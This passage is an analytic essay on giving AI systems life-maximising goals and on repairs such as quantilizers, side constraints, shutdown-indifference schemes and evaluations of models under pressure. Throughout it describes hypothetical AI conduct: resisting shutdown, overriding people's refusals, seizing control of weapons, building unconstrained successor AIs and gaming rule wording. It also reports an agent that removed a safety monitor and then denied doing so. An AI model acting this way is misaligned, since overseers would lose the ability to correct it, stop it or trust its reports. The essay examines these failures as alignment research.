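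### Whether tiny probabilities should decide

Wilkinson defends the principle behind this reasoning, which he calls fanaticism. Under this principle, a gamble with any chance of success above zero, however small, is better than any sure benefit, however large, if its finite prize is big enough.

Wilkinson's main example is a choice between two ways to spend $2,000. The money could buy bednets that are certain to save one person from malaria, or it could fund research into computers made of positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the distant future. The research has perhaps a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson concludes that funding the research is better.

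He accepts that this seems wrong but doubts we should trust our intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one in 100 chance of a false match as when the chance was one in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure themselves against a 1% chance of catastrophe.

Wilkinson also argues that rejecting fanaticism has stranger results than accepting it. Someone who rejects it must either let her ranking of two gambles change when every prize is multiplied by the same factor, or treat minute differences in probability as hugely important. In the second case, there will be two almost identical probabilities such that an astronomical prize at the lower one is no better than a trivial prize at the higher one.

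She may also have to take ancient history into account. Suppose she is unsure how good life was in the ancient Indus Valley. Her choice cannot affect it, but it is part of the total value of the world. Wilkinson shows that, with the right spread of uncertainty, adding this unknown value to both options makes the gamble at least as likely as the other option to reach any given level of total value, and more likely to reach some levels. She then has to prefer the gamble. Yet she knows she would no longer prefer it, whatever archaeologists discovered about the Indus Valley.

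*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how a series of reasonable choices can lead to a fanatical one. In its example, you are about to die, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. Ten times the reward for a 0.1% lower chance seems an excellent deal, so you accept. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 swaps, your ticket promises 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working, and you die that night.

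An AI could trade away people's consent in the same way. It might accept a slightly lower chance that people stay in control in return for ten times as much life, then repeat the trade until that chance was almost zero.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how good such gambles are must have one of three unwelcome features. It can be reckless and rank a chance of a large enough gain above any sure thing, however tiny the chance. It can be timid and sometimes rank a slightly riskier gamble below a safer one, however much better the prize. Or it can be non-transitive and rank A above B and B above C, but not A above C.

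Timid theories also have problems. One version ignores any probability below a threshold, such as one in 100,000. But a gamble with a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of success can still outweigh any sure thing, and is hardly less objectionable than one just below the threshold. A threshold of one in 10³⁰ would not protect the people in the BIOTA example, because a chance of one in 10¹⁷, which is above that threshold, was enough to condemn them. Another version limits how good a world can be. In a world that already seems close to the limit, helping a few people only if an unlikely conspiracy theory about the past is true can then be better than helping everyone only if it is false.

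Reckless theories lead to an obsession with infinity. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible. They can use their resources to build a utopia or to keep searching for infinite value. If they are reckless, they will probably devote nearly everything to the search, even as they grow more confident that it will fail. An AI with Mautner's rule about infinite risk might likewise keep using people's resources to defend against dangers it had almost ruled out.

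Beckstead and Thomas offer some reassurance that, in practice, the best way to pursue infinite value may be to help civilisation survive and flourish. A reckless agent might therefore behave quite normally for a long time. But it would care about people's welfare mainly as a means to infinite value, so its good behaviour would be weak evidence of how it would act once it no longer needed people.

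*Against Anti-Fanaticism* recommends a middle position that allows gaps in an agent's preferences, so that an agent choosing between a sure good and a tiny chance of a vast one may prefer neither. An AI with such gaps would not have to resist shutdown for the sake of a remote chance, but it would not have to accept shutdown either.

These arguments are too strong for anyone to dismiss large stakes just because the probabilities are small. But they are about which gamble is better, and they don't settle what an agent may do to people who refuse to take part. Beckstead and Thomas do not assume that one should always choose the best prospect, and they defend some of their principles only for cases where nobody's rights are at stake. Someone could agree with Wilkinson about the positronium research and still think it wrong to steal $2,000 to pay for it. A maximiser could not make this distinction,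 because it always does whatever it ranks highest.

Giving a life-maximising goal only a small share of an AI's objective may not help. Beckstead and Thomas consider someone who is unsure which of several theories of value is right. If she and all the theories rank gambles by expected utility, and she never goes against a ranking they all share, her own scale of value has to be a weighted sum of theirs:

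*u* = *α*₁*u*₁ + *α*₂*u*₂ + … + *α*ₙ*u*ₙ,

where each *u* is a scale of value and every weight *α* is above zero. If any of the theories is reckless, the sum is reckless too, however little weight that theory has.

The same arithmetic applies to an AI whose developers combine several goals. Suppose they give 99.9% of the weight to people's consent, scored from 0 to 1, and 0.1% to BIOTA, with all the life in Earth's history counting as one unit. Filling the asteroids with life would add three million units, or 3,000 points after weighting. Overruling everyone on Earth would lose 0.999 points. The AI would therefore overrule everyone if doing so raised the chance of filling the asteroids by one in 3,000.

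## Amending an objective and testing it again

A supporter who learns that her goal leads to a solar system of algae will probably answer that nobody meant that and that the goal only needs a small change. She may be right, but the changed goal is a new objective with its own highest-scoring world, so a judge has to test it again from the start. For example, giving people's consent 99.9% of the weight looked generous, but the AI still overruled everyone.

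### Replacing "more" with respect or a ban on harm

The simplest repair is to replace the goal of multiplying life with one of respecting it or not harming it. This removes forced multiplication completely, because an AI that follows Paul Taylor's duties of respect, or Korecki's rule against harming the biosphere, has no reason to fill lifeless asteroids with life or to make anyone have children.

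Protecting some living things still means harming others. An AI running a city's water supply kills trillions of bacteria whenever it adds chlorine. If its developers forbid it to harm any living thing, it has to leave the water untreated, and people will die of cholera. If they also count letting people die as harm, the AI breaks the ban whatever it does. The developers have to rank people above bacteria, which the ban doesn't do.

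The ban also has to allow for chance. A lorry carrying vaccines might hit a child, so an AI forbidden to take any risk of harm can't deliver them. Once the developers settle on an acceptable risk, say one in ten million per journey, they have decided how much risk a delivery is worth, which is the kind of weighing the ban was supposed to avoid.

*Why current language models should align* (2026), an essay by the animal advocacy group Animal Ethics, proposes a milder rule. Under it, AI systems should avoid causing significant suffering to sentient beings, or frustrating their important interests, when they can do so without significantly sacrificing other goals. A self-driving car would take a slightly different route to spare wild animals if the detour barely affected the trip. Bacteria almost certainly can't feel, so the AI could chlorinate the water under this rule. The rule doesn't protect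 trees either, which a biocentrist would consider a retreat.

The rule also stops protecting animals when that would require a large sacrifice from people. An AI managing a chicken farm would choose the kinder of two equally cheap ventilation systems, but it would keep the farm open for the farmer's sake. Animal Ethics presents the rule as a realistic first step and would eventually like AI systems to accept large trade-offs for the sake of any being that can feel. The AI would then again have to weigh the hens' interests against the farmer's.

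### Making extra life worth less

Another repair is to keep maximising but value each addition of life less than the one before. Let *B* be the amount of life, measured so that the Earth today has *B* = 1 and the asteroids, once filled with life, have 600,000. The last column of this table gives the chance of success above which a maximiser would risk all existing life to try to fill the asteroids, if failure would kill everything.

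| Score | Earth today | Asteroids full | Chance needed to gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| *B* | 1 | 600,000 | 1 in 600,000 |
| log₂(1 + *B*) | 1 | 19.2 | 1 in 19 |
| 2*B*/(1 + *B*) | 1 | Almost 2 | 1 in 2 |
| *B*, with a cap at 1 | 1 | 1 | It never gambles |

Diminishing value makes the AI far more careful with the life that already exists. But in the first three rows, the full asteroids still score higher than today's Earth, so an AI that was sure of success would fill them anyway. Diminishing value protects people only when the objective also contains something that protects them.

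The cap ends the growth. The AI then aims for only as much life as there is now, but any life counts, including algae. It will also try to make sure it keeps that amount. Like Bostrom's AI that keeps counting its 32 paperclips, it would use whatever resources it could get to raise its confidence from 99.9999% to 99.99999%, and taking control of every country's missiles might help it do that.

Suppose developers capped Mautner's total over time by telling an AI to produce another 10²⁴ kilogram-years of life, about as much as Earth has produced so far, and then stop counting. If the AI filled the asteroids with life first, it would reach the cap in under 1,700 years. After that, its objective would give it no reason to prevent all life from ending.

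### Choosing a good plan instead of the best one

Jessica Taylor proposed limiting the search instead of the goal. Her 2016 design, the quantilizer, starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as a human expert, would take each possible action. The quantilizer ranks these actions by the objective, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its original probability.

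Suppose an AI has to increase the plant life in a valley, and its base distribution consists of 10,000 equally likely plans of the sort foresters write. Of these, 9,999 are sensible and score from 0 to 100. The other plan evicts the villagers and floods the valley to grow algae, and it scores a million, so a maximiser always chooses it.

| How the AI chooses | Average score if the plan is sensible | Chance of the flood, one choice | Chance of the flood, a choice every day for a year |
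|---|---|---|---|
| Any plan at random | 50 | 1 in 10,000 | 3.6% |
| Random plan from the best 10% | 95 | 1 in 1,000 | 31% |
| Random plan from the best 1% | 99.5 | 1 in 100 | 97% |
| Best plan | None | Certain | Certain |

A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm from its choice is at most 1/*q* times the expected harm from copying the foresters. This bound includes harms that nobody thought to mention, which is an advantage over an objective that has to list everything people care about.

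The guarantee weakens with repeated use, as the last column shows. It also depends on the plans foresters ordinarily write. If 2% of those plans evict villagers and score well, they could make up the entire best 1%, and the quantilizer would then evict the villagers every time. It would also fail to fill the galaxy with life, because no forester writes plans for that, though most people will consider this an advantage.

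### Adding welfare and choice to the score

If an objective omits something people care about, developers can add it. Suppose they score three worlds from 0 to 100 on the amount of life, how well people and animals live, and how freely people choose. In one, the managed world, an AI keeps everyone happy in space habitats but decides how many children they have.

| World | Life | Welfare | Choice |
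|---|---|---|---|
| Free Earth | 10 | 60 | 90 |
| Managed habitats | 60 | 85 | 10 |
| Algae everywhere | 100 | 0 | 0 |

With equal weights, the free Earth wins narrowly, with 53.3 points against 51.7 for the managed habitats and 33.3 for the algae. If life gets 40% of the weight and the other two share the rest equally, the managed habitats win by 52.5 to 49. They overtake the free Earth when life's weight passes about 35%, and the algae win above 54%. A developer who gave life a weight of 36% rather than 34% would therefore have decided that an AI should control how many children people have, without noticing anything odd.

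She could multiply the three scores instead of adding them. The algae world scores zero for welfare and choice, so its product is zero however much life it contains. This is an improvement, but the free Earth gets 54,000 and the managed habitats 51,000, so raising choice in the habitats from 10 to 11 would put them ahead.

Choice is also hard to measure. An AI that counted the decisions people made could let them choose between 1,000 kinds of toothpaste but not let them vote. If it counted how often people got what they chose, it could persuade them to choose what it was already going to do.

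### Rules that no score can override

With a side constraint, the AI discards every plan that breaks the rule before it ranks the rest. If the rule forbids moving people from their homes without their agreement, the AI rejects any plan that does so, however much life their valley could support. This removes the failure that remained under heavy weights.

A maximiser will still look for the highest-scoring plan that the rule permits, and that plan may follow the rule's wording but defeat its purpose. The maximiser could buy the valley's only shop and close it, then tell each family that the neighbours had already agreed to go. It could also build a second AI that is not bound by the rule. Developers can forbid these tricks too, but only if they anticipate them.

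Shutdown has the same difficulty. Suppose an AI expects 1,000 points if it keeps running and none if people switch it off. It then has a reason to give up almost 1,000 points to stop them. The researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested awarding the AI the missing 1,000 points whenever someone presses the switch, so that it would gain nothing by resisting. In 2015 he and three colleagues pointed out that the AI would also gain nothing from a working switch, so it would not give up any points to mend a broken wire in it.

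Consent also protects only those who can give or withhold it, such as people asked to leave a valley. A tortoise can't refuse to come into existence, so an AI with a perfect rule about consent could still fill unclaimed asteroids with tortoises in chronic pain.

### Dividing confidence among moral views

Developers who don't know which moral view is right could have the AI weigh several, as the judge did when deciding whether to seed a planet. Suppose they are 99% confident in a human-centred view and 1% confident that more life is always better.

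| Option | Human-centred view | More-life view | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the asteroids alone | 100 | 0 | 99 |
| Fill a tenth of them | 99 | 60,000 | 698 |
| Fill them all, at the cost of everyone alive | 0 | 600,000 | 6,000 |

As in her case, the view with the biggest numbers can determine the AI's choice, even though the developers think that view is almost certainly false. A common solution is to score the options from 0 to 100 under every view, with 0 for the worst and 100 for the best. The expected scores are then 99, 98.1 and 1, so the AI leaves the asteroids alone.

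But this makes the result depend on which options the developers list. Suppose they add one that nobody would choose, torturing everyone and leaving the asteroids empty, which the human-centred view scores at −900. Because torture scores so much lower than the original options, their human-centred scores move close together on the new scale, becoming 100, 99.9 and 90. Filling a tenth of the asteroids now gets 99.001 overall and leaving them alone gets 99.000, so the AI should start building.

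Developers could instead divide the resources among the views in proportion to their confidence in each, so that no single view determined how everything was used. But 1% of the asteroids would still hold 6,000 times as much life as the Earth does. If most of the animals there suffered, the developers would have conceded a great deal to a view they thought was 99% likely to be wrong.

### Learning values instead of stating them

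Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, suggested in 2004 that an AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had much longer to think, rather than have developers write the values down. The AI would act where these wishes agreed. He called this coherent extrapolated volition.

In 2023 the philosopher Adrià Moret proposed including every sentient being, such as squirrels and any digital minds that can feel. The AI would build a detailed model of each mind and improve the model's knowledge and reasoning, without changing the being itself. It would then look for wishes that are compatible across all the models.

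Moret asks what we would think of an AI that considered only the wishes of men, or only those of one company's chief executive. Those men or that executive might come to care about everyone else after enough reflection, but nobody would want to rely on that. He thinks animals have even less reason to rely on us, given what people do to them in factory farms. He also thinks animals and digital minds are much more likely than people to suffer in astronomical numbers. Digital minds are easy to copy, and wild populations persist however badly their members live, whereas people in misery tend to fight back.

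The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that people already care about animals, so an AI that served people would care about them too, and that it is hard to justify building an AI that cared about animals more than we do. Moret answers that the risk of being wrong about human kindness is too high when the result could be large-scale suffering. I find it hard to see a good reply for someone who thinks animals matter for their own sake.

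Moret also proposes that the AI should count only the wishes of beings that exist when it makes each choice. If it tried to satisfy everyone who would exist afterwards, it could create trillions of digital minds whose only wish was to see the colour blue, and then show them blue. Under Moret's rule, existing beings decide whether to create others, whose wishes count once they exist. He accepts that people might still choose to seed planets, but expects the AI to intervene once suffering animals existed, because their wishes would then count. That works only if the AI is still there when those animals appear, perhaps billions of years later.

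The proposal would let developers correct a mistaken list of values, but if every being counted equally, people would have almost no influence, because insects outnumber them by more than a billion to one. Moret thinks it implausible that animals' wishes would harm us, although he admits that nobody knows what an improved squirrel would want. Researchers can measure how much a hen wants a nest box by making her push a heavy door to reach it, but they cannot test what she would want if she understood agriculture, and that understanding might make her more like a person than like other hens.

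Foxes and rabbits may also want incompatible things no matter how long they think. The researcher Seth Baum has pointed out that developers can't leave all the ethics to the AI, because they have to decide whose views count, how to identify them and how to combine them. A biocentrist will also object that forests would matter under this proposal only if some sentient being wanted them. Moret himself says that other considerations might outweigh his reasons, and that it isn't clear which proposal developers should attempt in practice.

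The most serious problem is that the AI could override a person's refusal based on what it calculates they would want after more thought. For example, a woman might tell the AI that she doesn't want to leave her valley, and it might move her anyway because it calculates that she would want to leave if she thought about it for a thousand years.

### Postponing what nobody can undo

The philosopher Toby Ord recommends that humanity first make itself safe from extinction and then spend a long time working out what future to aim for. In *The Precipice* (2020) he calls this second stage the long reflection, and he would leave bold changes, such as spreading among the stars, until after it. Humanity would lose little by waiting, since even 10,000 years is only two-millionths of the time the Sun has left in its present phase.

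This rule prevents an AI from making the worst permanent mistakes. The AI could restore a marsh, because people could drain it again, but it could not launch a capsule of microbes. It would also have to wait to create beings that can suffer, because killing them would not undo what they had felt.

Developers would still have to say how much permanence is too much, because almost everything has some permanent effect, including waiting. During the long reflection, a frog species could go extinct, and hens would live and die in factory farms. Someone would also have to stop impatient governments and companies from launching their own capsules, which brings back the danger of a central power that entrenches itself. An AI with a life-maximising objective could also use the wait to gather everything it would need when the ban ended.

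### A test of training under pressure

Each of these repairs helps only if developers can get it into a working system. In *Beyond the greenwash*, Trent Northen and Mingxun Wang of Bioaligned Labs tested whether extra training could make a model protect living systems under pressure. They trained three versions of an open model, Qwen3-30B, on texts about outcomes that are good for people, the biosphere and the AI's own continued capability. The texts included 198 World Bank project evaluations adapted into stories about decisions. The versions differed in how strongly the training pushed the model.

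Each model then faced 40 operational decisions at six levels of pressure. In 22 of them, one option did irreversible harm for a short-term gain, while another was good for everyone. This table gives the number of those 22 in which the model chose the irreversible harm:

| Pressure | Original model | Lightest training | Middle | Heaviest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Performance targets | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
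| One measure is all that counts | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threat to decommission the model | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Instruction to ignore side effects | 14 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Maximum | 17 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

The original model made the green choice every time until the pressure rose, so its good answers to easy questions did not predict what it would do later. A modest amount of training made a large difference. Northen and Wang expected the heaviest training to hold up best, but it held up least. They speculate that it made the model fragile and less able to reason. None of the models became too timid. All four went ahead in 16 cases where doing so was right, such as controlling crop pests.

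They also told the models to talk warmly about sustainability while basing their decisions on short-term business figures. With no other pressure, the original model chose irreversible harm in 20 of the 22 cases, and the lightly trained model did so in two.

The results are weaker when interests conflict, which is the case that matters most for life-centred goals. The main test always included an option that was good for everyone. Northen and Wang also used 64 other scenarios in which helping people, the biosphere or the AI could mean harming another of the three. Without pressure, the lightly and heavily trained models both made the harmful choice about 31% of the time. At maximum pressure, the figures were 38% and 52% respectively. Northen and Wang don't report which of the three the models harmed.

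Counting the AI's own capability as something to protect is also questionable. It gives the AI a reason to avoid shutdown, and training would have to overcome that reason whenever people wanted to switch it off.

Northen and Wang also ran the pressure test on 21 deployed models and found that most expressed high concern for living things but gave way under pressure. The average rate of harmful choices ranged from zero to 93%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 both scored zero, but Claude models helped write the scenarios, which may have given these two an advantage. The test is also small, and the researchers ran it only once per model. Updating one software library moved the original model's average from 25% to about 20%, a change two-thirds as large as the gap between the three trained versions. The benefit of the training is much larger than that change and looks real, but the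 surprising order among the three versions needs another test.

### What developers now tell their models

The largest companies have not given their models a goal like Mautner's. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one its models should pursue on their own initiative. The October 2026 revision of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

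The new Spec has rules against the tricks that a maximiser would look for, and one of them covers the case of the woman in the valley. A model may help her think about whether she would regret staying, but it is "not to treat its prediction" of her eventual decision as a decision she has already made. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this passage. It also reports a new section that requires models to support oversight, correction and shutdown, and a note that they should not get round a restriction by delegating the task.

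None of the five values names animals or ecosystems. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes care as attending to the circumstances of those affected, which a reader could take to include a hen. The firmest limits, the red lines, are about people. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) introduced them with the statement that "human safety and human rights are paramount", and Mowshowitz found them unchanged.

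A change to the rule about controlling side effects could matter for ecosystems. Previously only OpenAI could set the rule aside, but it is now a default that users can override. In Northen and Wang's test, the original model went from three harmful choices to 14 when it was instructed to ignore side effects. Mowshowitz regrets the rule change, though he notes an AI model's opinion that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

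Microsoft published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026. The code is meant to keep people in meaningful control of superintelligence and to guide models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). According to the magazine THE Journal, models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Under a code like this, the safety of animals depends on what the people in control want.

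Anthropic goes furthest in considering non-human life. Animal Ethics reports that the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 refers to the "welfare of animals and all sentient beings". The model is meant to weigh this welfare among many other considerations, and it ranks below the requirement not to undermine human oversight. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with the rules of action in OpenAI's Spec. Both companies still put human control ahead of any larger purpose the model might have.

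Writing a rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and a week before revising it, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

### One goal, amended and tested again

Suppose a conservation charity wants to give an advanced AI the goal of "as much life as possible", and agrees to amend the goal whenever it fails a test. The first two changes replace the goal, and each later row adds a rule to the goal in the row above.

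| Goal | Highest-scoring world | Suffering | Extra lives | Can people refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much life as possible | All reachable matter becomes whatever lives most cheaply | Ignored | Always wanted | No |
| As much life as the Earth has now | The same mass of anything, even algae, under heavy guard | Ignored | Not wanted | No, if refusing puts the total at risk |
| Every wild species alive in its present habitat | Today's ecosystems, with people kept out of the way | Continues, parasites included | Only to replace losses | No, farmers may have to leave |
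| Cause no serious suffering that a cheap alternative avoids | Much the same, with gentler methods | The AI adds less, but nature's continues | Only to replace losses | No |
| Act only with the agreement of the people affected, and stop when told | Whatever conservation people agree to | Depends on what they agree to | Only to replace losses | Yes, unless the AI manipulates them |
| Do nothing irreversible without long public debate | The same, but slower | The same | The same | Yes, and later generations keep more of the choice |

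The last version is a reasonable job description for an AI that works for conservationists, but it is far from the charity's original goal. Nearly all the protection for people comes from the last two rules, which would improve almost any other goal just as much.

The amended goal has a drawback that an ecocentrist will notice. If a town debates for years and then votes to drain the last marsh where a rare frog lives, the AI has to let it happen. The charity could allow the AI to refuse to run the pumps, as a conscientious engineer might. But if the charity also let the AI stop the townspeople from running the pumps themselves, they would no longer be able to refuse, and the goal would fail the test that the last two rules were added to pass.
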